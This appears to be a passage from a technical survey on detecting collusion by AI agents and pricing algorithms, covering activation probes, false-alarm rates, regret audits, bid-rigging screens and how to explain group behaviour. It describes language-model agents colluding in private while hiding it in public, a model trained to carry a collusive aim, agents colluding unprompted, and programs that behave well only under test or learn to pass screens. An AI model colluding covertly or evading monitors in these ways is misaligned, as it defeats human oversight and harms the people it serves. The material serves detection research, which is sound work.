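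To measure the decision more directly, they trained another probe on the agents that could choose whether to join. These agents all had the same kind of prompt, so the probe couldn't use differences in instructions to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The table gives agent-level AUROCs for this free-choice probe and the one trained on refusers.

| Groups compared | Main differences | Probe trained with refusers | Free-choice probe |
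|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, aim and decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same groups, with the instruction and private messages removed | Only what the agents wrote in public | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers that joined and free choosers that refused | Decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive aim trained into their weights and agents trained on honest replies | Weights, aim and decision | 0.995 | 0.93 |

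The free-choice probe's 0.73 suggests the activations contain some information about the decision. The 0.98 is harder to interpret because Mohsin and Rahman identified joiners partly by whether they had agreed in private, and an agent's own private messages were still in its context when it wrote in public. They report that the probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private, so it seems to respond to agreement more than to secrecy.

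When the model chooses freely, joining and refusing aren't randomly assigned either. If some cases are more tempting than others, the probe may partly detect how tempting the case is. Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on. Mohsin and Rahman therefore rely on conclusions that several contrasts support.

For the last row of the table, they removed the instruction to collude. They trained one copy of the model on replies from colluders who had acted and another on replies from honest coordinators, then gave both the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probes distinguished the two even on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target. This is good evidence that a probe can respond to something other than an instruction, which may be a collusive aim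 or a trace of the style of the colluders' replies.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the pattern the probe detects affects behavior. When they erased it from colluders' activations while the agents wrote, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the pattern to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. The model evidently uses the pattern when it colludes, but the pattern isn't enough to cause collusion. Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect an active collusive aim that the agent hasn't refused, and to a lesser extent the decision to act.

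The probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) on Shi and colleagues' code-checking agents, which began colluding without being instructed to. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. A low probe score is therefore not evidence that agents are innocent.

### Scores that already contain the outcome

A detector can look much better when it is tested after the vote. The benchmark counts a collusion attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target, which honest committees rarely choose. After the vote, a rule that flags any discussion in which someone voted for the target therefore has an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule catches no attempts because there are no votes to check. Language-model judges also depended heavily on the result, with AUROCs of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

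Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including the 588 that failed. The auction study has a similar weakness. Each seller's memory had to include its asking price, so the judge could see the price. This means the study's coordination scores and prices are not independent of each other as evidence of collusion.

Scoring before the vote also helps test how much any reader of the public discussion could have known. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public. Mohsin and Rahman labeled the position each agent took in each round and trained a classifier on these labels. When they allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent discussions, the classifier caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86%.

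That gap doesn't show that reading activations is a better way to detect a decision to collude, because the public discussion often held little evidence and the probe had indirect access to the private instruction. A simple word-based classifier given the private prompts and messages caught 49% of attempts. An operator who can read the prompts would see the instruction without a probe. The probe is more useful when the operator can't read them, for example after someone has tampered with an agent's input.

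### False alarms when collusion is rare

To use a score as an alarm, a tester has to choose a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent groups above it, and the recall is the share of colluding groups above it. How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common collusion is. If a share s of all groups collude, then

share of alarms that are real = s × recall / [s × recall + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate]

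Suppose 10 groups out of 10,000 collude. A monitor with 86% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 8.6 of them on average but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent groups, so only 8% of its alarms are real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 groups colluded, 91% of its alarms would be real.

A stricter threshold helps a great deal. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe trained with refusers still caught 70% of attempts. In the example with 10 colluding groups, it would raise 7 real alarms and about 10 false ones. The free-choice probe is weaker. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.91 for whole committees but caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. More training examples did not clearly improve it.

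AUROC can hide this weakness because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would produce far too many false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman reanalyzed activations released with the earlier benchmark and found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 on tasks unlike the training task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same detectors caught only 17% to 23% of collusion. These percentages are rough estimates because each set of tasks had at most 36 honest episodes, so a single false alarm meant a rate of at least 2.8%.

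A threshold set on one task may also give too many false alarms on another. A probe trained on committee discussions ranked colluding code-review groups above honest ones almost perfectly, and a probe trained on code reviews did nearly as well on committees. But the thresholds chosen for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% and 4.0% on the new tasks. In the experiment with trained-in aims, the probe trained with refusers flagged every colluding group, but also 21% of the groups trained on honest replies. Testers can reset the threshold using honest runs of the new task, without examples of collusion.

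Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate further. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each round has a 63% chance of flagging an innocent group at least once in 100 rounds. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes a standard way to prevent this. After each round, the tester divides the probability of the new score if the agents are colluding by its probability if they are innocent, then multiplies the result by the ratios from all earlier rounds. The tester raises an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

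For α = 1%, the product has to reach 100. Ratios of 4, 0.5, 10 and 6 give running products of 4, 2, 20 and 120, so the test raises an alarm in the fourth round. If the group is innocent, the average product stays at 1 however long the run lasts, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Real collusion usually takes longer to confirm this way than with a single test whose length is fixed in advance. The guarantee also requires the tester to know how innocent groups score on the task. If they score higher than expected, the product can grow from round to round without any collusion.

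## Testing from records when the agents cannot be re-run

A competition authority that suspects two pricing programs of colluding usually can't freeze them, force a price cut or pair them with different programs, but it can get records of each seller's prices and sales. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) argue that records have an advantage over experiments because a live market presents a program with far more situations than a tester can simulate, and because a program could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

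However, a log shows only what happened at the price a seller charged in each round. To decide whether a seller was competing, the authority has to work out what that seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge.

### Regret in a short log

Regret is the average profit per round that a seller missed by not choosing differently, holding fixed what its rivals did. (*Colosseum* applied the same idea to an agent's choice in a shared task.) Let pₜ be the price the seller charged in round t, and let uₜ(p) be the profit it would have made in that round at price p. Over T rounds, external regret compares the log with the best single price:

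external regret = the largest value, over all prices p, of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. If σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to every price, then

calibrated regret = the largest value, over all rules σ, of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Suppose the example market has three permitted prices and the log covers ten rounds:

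| Rounds | Rival's price | Seller 1's price | Profit at 1.50 | Profit at 1.70 | Profit at 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 0.374 | 0.400 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.374 | 0.400 | 0.337 |

Seller 1 earned 0.321 per round. It would have earned 0.319 by charging the best single price, 1.70, in every round, so external regret is slightly negative and reveals no mistake. But the seller would have earned 0.063 more at 1.70 in each of the two rounds in which it charged 1.90. Replacing 1.90 with 1.70 would therefore have gained it an average of 2 × 0.063/10 ≈ 0.013 per round. Replacing either of the other two prices would have gained nothing, so calibrated regret is 0.013.

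External regret does not detect the two bad rounds because the seller did well in other rounds by adjusting to its rival. Hartline and colleagues give an example of collusion that goes undetected for the same reason. One seller can recognize customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would earn it more, but it would earn more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66.

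The audit therefore counts a seller as non-colluding if its calibrated regret shrinks toward zero as the log grows. Sellers' prices can still move together under this definition. If two hotels in a business district both charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, neither has any regret. When every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, the market approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. The audit treats this outcome as competitive even if shared information makes the prices rise and fall together.

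### The data an audit needs

The table above lists profits at all three prices, but a real log shows the profit at only one price per round. Hartline and colleagues address this by requiring the seller to choose its prices partly at random and to record the probabilities. For each round, the auditor needs the probability of every permitted price, the price the seller charged, and the quantity it sold.

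Suppose a seller charges 1.70 with a probability of 10% and sells to 57% of customers when it does. In each round at that price, the auditor divides 0.57 by 0.10 and records 5.7 as the estimated sales at 1.70. In all other rounds, the auditor records zero for 1.70. An entry of 5.7 makes no sense by itself, but about nine in ten entries are zero, so the average is about 0.57.

The seller passes if its estimated calibrated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r, where r is a target that the regulator sets. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r fails with the same probability. Here α is the accepted risk of a wrong result. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

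T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of permitted prices, p̄ is the highest of them and π is the lowest probability that the seller gives to any price.

For the three-price market with α = 5%, π = 5% and r = 0.025, the formula gives about 270 million rounds, or about 500 years if prices change every minute. This value of r is strict enough to catch two sellers that usually charge 1.90. The bound is a worst case, and the estimate may become accurate much sooner. But the margin of error in the pass rule comes from the same calculation, so a competitive seller with a much shorter log can fail for lack of data. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge in a 2025 refinement of the audit that the bound is large, and suggest using the method for online markets with very frequent transactions.

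Random pricing also adds to the seller's regret. In the 2024 version, a seller can make any good algorithm auditable by charging a completely random price in a share kπ of rounds. With 15 prices (k = 15) and π at 0.1%, that share is 1.5%. If the highest price is 1, the added regret is at most 0.015. Halving π halves the added regret but roughly quadruples the amount of data needed.

Few existing records meet these conditions. A language-model agent that names one price per round doesn't report how likely it was to name another, so the regulator would have to require suitable logs before the dispute began. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) offers a partial solution for programs that change their behavior slowly. The auditor can estimate the probabilities from how often such a program charged each price within a window of time. The paper leaves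 open how to check from the log that the program changed slowly.

### Prices the seller never tried

The refinement also drops the requirement that a seller try every price. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow. Sales can't rise when the price does, so the auditor uses the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did charge. If the seller never charged a lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The result is the pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the log.

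This lets sellers skip some prices, but a seller that never experiments still fails. Suppose a seller always charges the competitive price of 1.473 and sells to 47.1% of customers. If 1.925 is also a permitted price, the auditor has to assume that the seller could have sold just as much at that price. The assumed regret is at least (1.925 − 1.473) × 0.471 ≈ 0.21 per round, although the true regret is zero. The seller has to charge higher prices sometimes to show that customers would leave. Hartline and colleagues accept this requirement because a more lenient rule would sometimes pass sellers whose true regret is high.

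Passing the audit certifies one seller's conduct in one run, not the program that produced it. Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with a program that secretly flips a coin before the first round and then either colludes or competes throughout. If the flip leads it to compete, the program passes. They prove that no method could reliably estimate the regret averaged over both outcomes of the flip, because the log contains only one of them.

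Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller whose program optimizes badly will also have high regret. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are readily available, so a seller that wants to maximize profit has little reason to use a bad one. That may justify a rule requiring low regret, but high regret could still be the result of bad design rather than collusion.

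### Unknown costs

Calculating regret also requires the seller's unit cost, which the auditor may know only within a range. The auditor uses whichever cost in the range makes the seller's regret lowest. A seller therefore passes if any cost in the range would make its prices a good response to the market.

A wide range can excuse even the monopoly price. By the earlier formula for the competitive price, 1.925 is a seller's best response to a rival at 1.925 if the unit cost is

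1.925 − 0.25/(1 − 0.365) ≈ 1.53

If two sellers have a true cost of 1 and always charge 1.925, they would have no regret under an assumed cost of 1.53. More data wouldn't help, because their regret at that cost really is zero.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers without memory, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, played for a million rounds. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the prices of 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail the test if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. This comparison apparently leaves out the margin of error. With 19 prices and 1% exploration, the published formula gives a margin above 100, so no seller could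 have passed the formal test.

They suggest a legal remedy. They see the audit as a *per se* rule, which makes failing it a violation without any inquiry into effects. To narrow the range of costs, they would add the kind of case-by-case investigation that US courts call the rule of reason. Pricing software could also log the cost its owner entered.

### Missing bids

The seller's cost matters less if the seller could have gained by charging more, because a firm that raises its price without losing many sales is better off whatever its costs are. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to test bids for public contracts in Japan.

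In these auctions, each firm submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bidder wins the contract and receives the amount it bid. The data cover about 7,000 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. For every bid, Chassang and colleagues computed

Δ = (the firm's bid − the lowest bid among its rivals) / the reserve price

where the reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. A negative Δ means the firm won, and a positive one means it lost. Competing firms should produce many narrow wins and losses, but the distribution has a gap around zero. Winning bids tend to stand alone, with few losing bids just above them.

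Suppose a firm that bids 95 wins 30% of the time, and a firm that bids 96 wins 29.9% of the time because there are so few bids in between. If fulfilling the contract costs c, bidding 96 instead of 95 changes expected profit by

0.299 × (96 − c) − 0.300 × (95 − c) = 0.204 + 0.001c

which is positive for any cost. In general, raising a bid by 1% has to reduce the chance of winning by at least 1%, or a competing firm would raise it. In parts of the Japanese data, the chance of winning hardly changed. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme gaps are inconsistent with competition whatever the firms knew about each other or about the contract.

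One plausible reason for the gap is that a cartel has already chosen the winner and the other firms bid clearly higher to avoid winning by accident, but the gap alone doesn't establish why they bid this way.

A second test is whether a firm would have profited from bidding lower. Many losing bids exceeded the winning bid by no more than 2% of the reserve price, so a firm that cut all its bids by 2% would have raised its chance of winning by 349% in the city auctions and 307% in the national ones. Such a cut is profitable unless the firm's margin is below about 2.6% of its bid. This test does depend on the firm's costs, but in these data it was generally more informative than the test for higher bids.

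Several checks support the link to collusion. The gap was much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price than among those above 90%, where a cartel would be expected to bid. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group, suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time. The gap also vanishes when the same calculation leaves out each auction's lowest bid, so rounding doesn't explain it.

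Chassang and colleagues caution that a failed test isn't proof of collusion. They assume that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's costs for the next, which would be wrong if a busy firm had to hire more workers. Competing firms may also take turns winning, because a firm that has just won may be too busy to bid low. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, these firms should have similar costs and similar recent records. If the firms that barely lost are much more likely to have won recently, the difference suggests that the firms arranged to take turns.

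Firms can also learn to pass a screen. Kawai and Nakabayashi ran a field experiment in which they showed some firms evidence that those firms might be rigging bids. Afterward, their test no longer rejected the hypothesis that these firms were competing, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it. Passing a screen is therefore weaker evidence of competition once bidders know what the screen measures. Software optimized to pass the screen could presumably also do so while colluding.

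### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that one seller can pass the regret audit while prices in its market are close to the monopoly level. This would be true even if every practical problem with the audit were solved, so that the auditor knew the seller's cost and had unlimited data.

In the main model, two sellers with no costs offer identical products at prices up to 1. The cheaper seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm whose regret vanishes against any opponent. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the learner, so it can't punish a price cut.

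A particular distribution shows how prices stay high. Let the second seller choose its prices so that the chance of a price above p is 0.37/p for any p from 0.37 up to 1, and let it charge exactly 1 in the remaining 37% of rounds. If the learner charges p, it sells only when the second seller is more expensive, so it earns

p × 0.37/p = 0.37

at every price in the range. A slight change to the distribution makes the top of the range the most profitable, and the learner settles just below 1. It then sells in 37% of rounds at almost the full price. The second seller sells in the other 63%, at an average price of about 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 per round, and customers pay 0.74 on average. This matches the level of 2/e ≈ 0.74 that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report from numerical calculations.

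The learner passes the audit because no other price would have earned it more against this distribution. The second seller fails badly, with regret of about 0.63 per round, because the learner's price is always just below 1 and the second seller could have sold to everyone by charging slightly less. Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the second seller. According to both papers, prices must be competitive if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. A regulator therefore has to audit every seller in the market, since one seller's pass is little evidence about the price its customers pay.

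The weaker test, external regret, isn't enough even when both sellers pass it. In a market constructed in the 2025 refinement, one seller uses a mean-based algorithm, which almost always charges whichever price would have earned the most so far. The other seller manipulates it into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet external regret vanishes for both. The manipulation matters because prices end up at or next to the competitive level when all sellers use mean-based algorithms in standard pricing games, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves.

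### What the audit then measures

The second seller's regret of 0.63 measures extra profit that it could not have kept earning. If it had started undercutting the learner, the learner would have lowered its own price and the high profits would have disappeared. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the two sellers' choices of algorithm can form a Nash equilibrium, so neither would gain by switching to a different one. This result contradicts the view, which they attribute to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues, that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimize.

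Regret gives a different answer from the best-response gain because it holds the rival's prices fixed, while the best-response gain takes the rival's reactions into account. The example market shows the difference, if the auditor knows demand and cost:

| What both sellers do | Calibrated regret per round | Best-response gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1.473 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge 1.925 and punish any cut permanently | 0.075 | 0 |
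| Always charge 1.925, whatever the rival does | 0.075 | 22% |

The last two pairs produce identical logs and identical regret, although only one relies on threats. Regret measures whether a seller passed up profit available in single rounds. It can't distinguish genuine from spurious collusion, so a regulator still needs an experiment or access to the policy to do that.

For a regulator concerned only with prices, that may be acceptable. But a rule against regret requires sellers to ignore how their rivals will react. In a 1988 ruling that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Stephen Breyer doubted that courts could enforce such a requirement, which was one reason courts had not banned high prices that arise without an agreement. Hartline and colleagues answer that algorithms with vanishing regret exist, so firms can comply by installing one. This makes the rule feasible for software, though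 it wasn't for managers. Whether a seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution deserves a penalty for collusion depends on which definition of collusion the law adopts.

### Gasoline stations that adopted algorithms

Records can also show how a market changes when its sellers start using pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German gasoline stations in a 2020 working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024. According to Hartline and colleagues' summary of the working paper, prices rose substantially after both firms in a duopoly switched from manual to algorithmic pricing.

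This evidence comes from a real market rather than a simulation. Attributing the increase to the software requires ruling out other changes that happened at the same time. For instance, stations may have been more likely to buy the software when they expected demand to grow. A comparison with similar stations that didn't switch would help, provided that the reason for switching didn't itself affect prices.

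Even if the software raised prices, there are several possible explanations. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have explored too little to discover that a cut would be profitable. One program may have been learning while its rival set prices without reacting to it. Or managers may have charged too little before, in which case a station's price should rise when it adopts the software, even if its rival hasn't adopted it. If prices rose only after the second station switched, this last explanation would be less likely, but the others would still be possible.

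To distinguish retaliation from poor exploration, an investigator could look for natural substitutes for the forced price cut, such as a typing error or a national promotion that lowered one station's price for reasons unrelated to its local rival. If wholesale costs were unchanged and the rival regularly responded with cuts that cost the first station more than it had gained, retaliation would be the better explanation.

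## Explanations that only restate the outcome

Suppose an investigator shows that two pricing agents keep prices high, and explains this by saying that each agent tends to collude. If the only evidence for that tendency is the collusion itself, the explanation just restates the outcome. It can't be wrong, because if prices had fallen, the investigator could have said that the agents tend to compete. It also doesn't help predict whether either agent will collude with its next partner.

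The standard example of this fault comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In a mock examination, a candidate for a medical degree must explain why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it contains a *virtus dormitiva*, or dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors praise him.

His answer does attribute the sleep to the opium rather than the late hour, and a doctor could test that by giving some patients a harmless pill instead. Similarly, a "tendency to collude" places the cause in the agents rather than the market. But we can't tell from it how strong the tendency is, when it will appear or what would remove it. A chemist who extracts morphine from opium and measures how much of it makes people drowsy can predict a new batch's effect before anyone takes it.

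A number can also just restate the outcome. For example, if a tester infers *Colosseum*'s weight on a coalition's goal from how agents behaved, that weight can't explain the behavior, though it might predict what the same agents do in another task.

### From groups to individuals

Explaining a group's behavior by each agent's tendency can look scientific because many social scientists have recommended explaining groups by their members. Methodological individualism is the doctrine that social phenomena must be explained by showing how they result from individuals' actions, and those actions by the beliefs and aims behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* credits the doctrine to the sociologist Max Weber, who set it out in *Economy and Society* (1922). Van Bouwel's *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate* identifies three periods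 of lively debate about it: around 1900, the 1950s, and the 1980s and 1990s.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave an example of a good explanation of this kind. Someone walking through a wood takes the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth a little, which makes that route slightly easier for the next person. Eventually there is a path that nobody planned. The explanation relies on each person's preference for easy routes, which is different from a tendency to make paths. An observer could check for that preference by watching one person cross a different wood.

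The doctrine also guards against a common mistake in talk of collusion: assuming that whatever benefits a group gives each member a reason to do it. The political theorist Jon Elster made this objection to the Marxist claim that capitalists keep some workers unemployed to hold down wages. Any single capitalist would gain by hiring more workers while the others held back. Similarly, "the sellers charge 1.925 because it earns them both more" doesn't explain why neither undercuts the other.

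An explanation can refer to individuals and still only restate the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of researchers who discover that crime rates depend on the severity of punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught. They would infer that criminals weigh costs against benefits. That inference is about individuals, but because it was derived from the crime rates, it can't independently support the researchers' explanation of them. In the 1950s, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called explanations that reach individuals "rock-bottom" and those that stop earlier "half-way". By that standard, a statistical finding that crime fell because there were fewer young men is only half-way, but it would be a real discovery and could turn out to be false.

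Weber's version of the doctrine requires mental states, which programs may not have. The tester can use the agent's policy instead and measure it without deciding what the agent believes or wants.

### Five checks on three invented models

An explanation in terms of individual agents makes real predictions if it passes five checks:

1. Measure the individual property outside the group it is supposed to explain.
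2. Fix the measurement, and the rule for turning it into a prediction, before seeing what the group does.
3. Predict groups that played no part in forming the explanation, including some that should not collude.
4. Do better than a simple baseline, such as the average rate of collusion.
5. Change the property and see whether the outcome changes as predicted.

Suppose a tester wants to explain why agents in the code-checking task accept each other's incomplete logs. The tester gives three models 100 incomplete logs each, with no partner present. In this invented example, model A accepts 90, model B accepts 60 and model C accepts 20.

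Before running any pairs, the tester writes down a prediction that the probability of both agents accepting will equal the product of their solo acceptance rates. The tester then runs 100 pairs of each kind for ten episodes and counts the pairs in which both agents accept in the last episode.

| Pairing | Predicted from solo rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 81% | 79% |
| A and B | 54% | 71% |
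| A and C | 18% | 17% |
| B and B | 36% | 55% |
| B and C | 12% | 9% |
| C and C | 4% | 5% |

The solo measurement and the written rule make these predictions falsifiable. If the tester had instead assigned each pairing its own tendency after seeing the results, any six numbers would have fit.

A tester can infer a tendency from collusion as long as they use it to predict something else. If two A agents choose independently and jointly accept 79% of the time, each accepts √0.79 ≈ 89% of the time. The same calculation gives about 22% for each C agent. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted joint acceptance rate of 20% when A meets C, close to the observed 17%, which was not used in the calculation.

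Testing the pairs that an explanation predicts will rarely collude is as important as testing the pairs it predicts will collude. A rival explanation, that all language models tend to collude, predicts the results for pairs of A agents about as well but does badly on any pair that includes C. A tester who ran only pairs of A agents couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

The average rate across the six pairings is 39%. Guessing 39% for every pairing would be wrong by 29 points on average, while the predictions from solo rates are wrong by 7. If those predictions had also been wrong by 29 points, knowing each model's solo rate would have been no more useful than knowing the average.

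The claim that agents achieve more by working together may need a different baseline. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the group's performance by the best that a single agent can do with the same total budget. If five agents solve 60% of a set of problems, and one agent with five times the usual computation also solves 60%, the ratio is 1 and the interaction has added nothing.

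To change the property, the tester could add a line to A's prompt that lowers its solo rate from 90% to 30%. Joint acceptance should then fall from 81% to 9% for two A agents, and from 18% to 6% for A and C. Pairs without A should stay the same. If two A agents still jointly accepted 79% of the time, the solo rate would have been useful for predicting joint acceptance but would not have been its cause.

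### When the solo score is not enough

Predictions from the solo rates are too low for two of the pairings. A and B jointly accept in 71% of cases, compared with a predicted 54%, and two B agents do so in 55%, compared with a predicted 36%. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. These two results would be the only evidence for an explanation that B has a special tendency to collude with A and with copies of itself.

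The tester can measure each agent separately again, this time with scripted partners. Suppose A and C accept at their usual rates whatever the partner does, but B accepts 85% of the time after its partner accepts and 40% of the time after its partner rejects.

Beside A, which accepts 90% of the time, B should accept at a rate of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.81. The predicted joint rate is then 0.9 × 0.81, or about 72%. Beside another B, its rate r has to satisfy

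r = 0.85r + 0.40(1 − r)

which gives r ≈ 0.73 and a joint rate of 53%. Beside C, the joint rate should be 10%. All three predictions are within two points of the observed rates.

The tester thought of this revision after seeing the results, so the tester still has to use it to predict something new, such as how B behaves beside a fourth model. But the revised property no longer just restates the outcome, because it describes how an agent responds to a partner and is measured one agent at a time. The single solo rate did not show this response.

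### Predicting cascades from one agent's answers

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports this kind of measurement for a simpler group behavior than collusion, the spread of a post through a social network. Each of 1,000 agents could see how many of its contacts had shared a political post. A few randomly chosen agents shared it at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent decided again whether to share it, if it had not already done so. The spread ended when a round produced no new sharers.

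The agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. Each agent's prompt described it as a social-media user trying to maximize engagement and included the fact that m of the k peers it followed supported the post. The agent had to answer yes or no and had no memory of earlier decisions.

To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post in one decision when m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts. Two posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights.

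The number of contacts an agent had and the number who shared a post both affected whether the agent shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that saw the same fraction share it, 20 of 100, did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once 28% to 34% of them had shared it, but an agent with 152 contacts needed only 8% to 12%.

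The step from one decision to a whole cascade takes some arithmetic. An agent gets a new chance to share each time another contact does, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if the probabilities at the first three chances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75.

Now imagine a network in which every agent has exactly three contacts. Let ρ be the share of agents that start the cascade, and let q be the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared. An agent at the end of a link has two other contacts who could have influenced it, so

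q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × [2q(1 − q) × F(1, 3) + q² × F(2, 3)]

The bracket covers the cases in which one or both of those contacts have shared. While q is small, the bracket is about 2 × F(1, 3) × q, so each new sharer leads to about 2 × F(1, 3) more. When one of their three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agents shared it 82% of the time, so each sharer would lead to 1.64 more and the cascade would grow. They shared the other posts at most 23% of the time under the same condition, so each sharer would lead to at most 0.46 more and the cascade would die out.

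Agents in real networks have different numbers of contacts, and the full theory averages over these numbers. Baumann and Starnini applied it to two random networks, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five, and to a network with a few highly connected hubs. They then ran the cascades with the language model making every decision.

The predictions closely matched the sizes of these cascades and the share of agents that had to start a post for a small cascade to become a large one. On the sparsest network, only the gun-rights post made a sudden jump, reaching about 73% of agents once about 1.6% had started it.

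### Leaving out the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini then repeated the predictions without using the number of contacts. They averaged the measured responses so that an agent's probability of sharing depended only on the fraction of its contacts that had shared. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing was therefore treated the same as one with 20 of 100.

On the network with hubs, the predicted size of the cascade was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. Highly connected agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the averaged response overstated how easily the other agents were persuaded. For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, the averaged response was instead too low. It gave an agent with one sharing contact out of three a 45% probability of sharing instead of 82%, and the prediction missed the large cascade.

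The size of these errors depends partly on the kind of average. The main version gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number, so on the network with hubs, the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts supplied 94% of the weight. Other weightings still left an error of at least 2.9 points for every post and network. That is much smaller than 38 points, but it shows that a better average doesn't fully make up for the missing number.

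Measuring the response in one large group did no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched this response by the fraction of contacts sharing the post, even the smallest group of starting agents set off a large cascade on every network. When they matched it by the number of contacts sharing the post, it hardly spread.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the success of the full measurement was to be expected. The agents saw only the post and two numbers, so f described everything about them that could affect a decision. Small gaps remained, mainly for the post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted. On the two random networks, its cascades were closer to the prediction from the fraction alone. Small errors in the measured probabilities are a plausible cause of these gaps, since the agents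 had nothing else to respond to.

The study does well on most of the five checks. The measurement needed no network, the predictions included cascades that should die out, and the full response generally outperformed the simpler ones. Changing the post changed both the response and the cascades, as the theory predicted, though altering the agents' instructions while keeping the post the same would change the property more directly. The evidence comes from a single model and prompt, and the agents had no memory, payoffs or messages to exchange, whereas colluding agents usually have at least one of these.

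### A group bias that single agents did not show

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reported what looks like the opposite result, a group with a preference that its members lacked. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent named a letter from a list, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a population, but with each of the four models tested, they came to agree on one letter.

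When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A. Single agents with empty memories already chose A far more often than any other letter, so their solo preference predicted the group's choice well.

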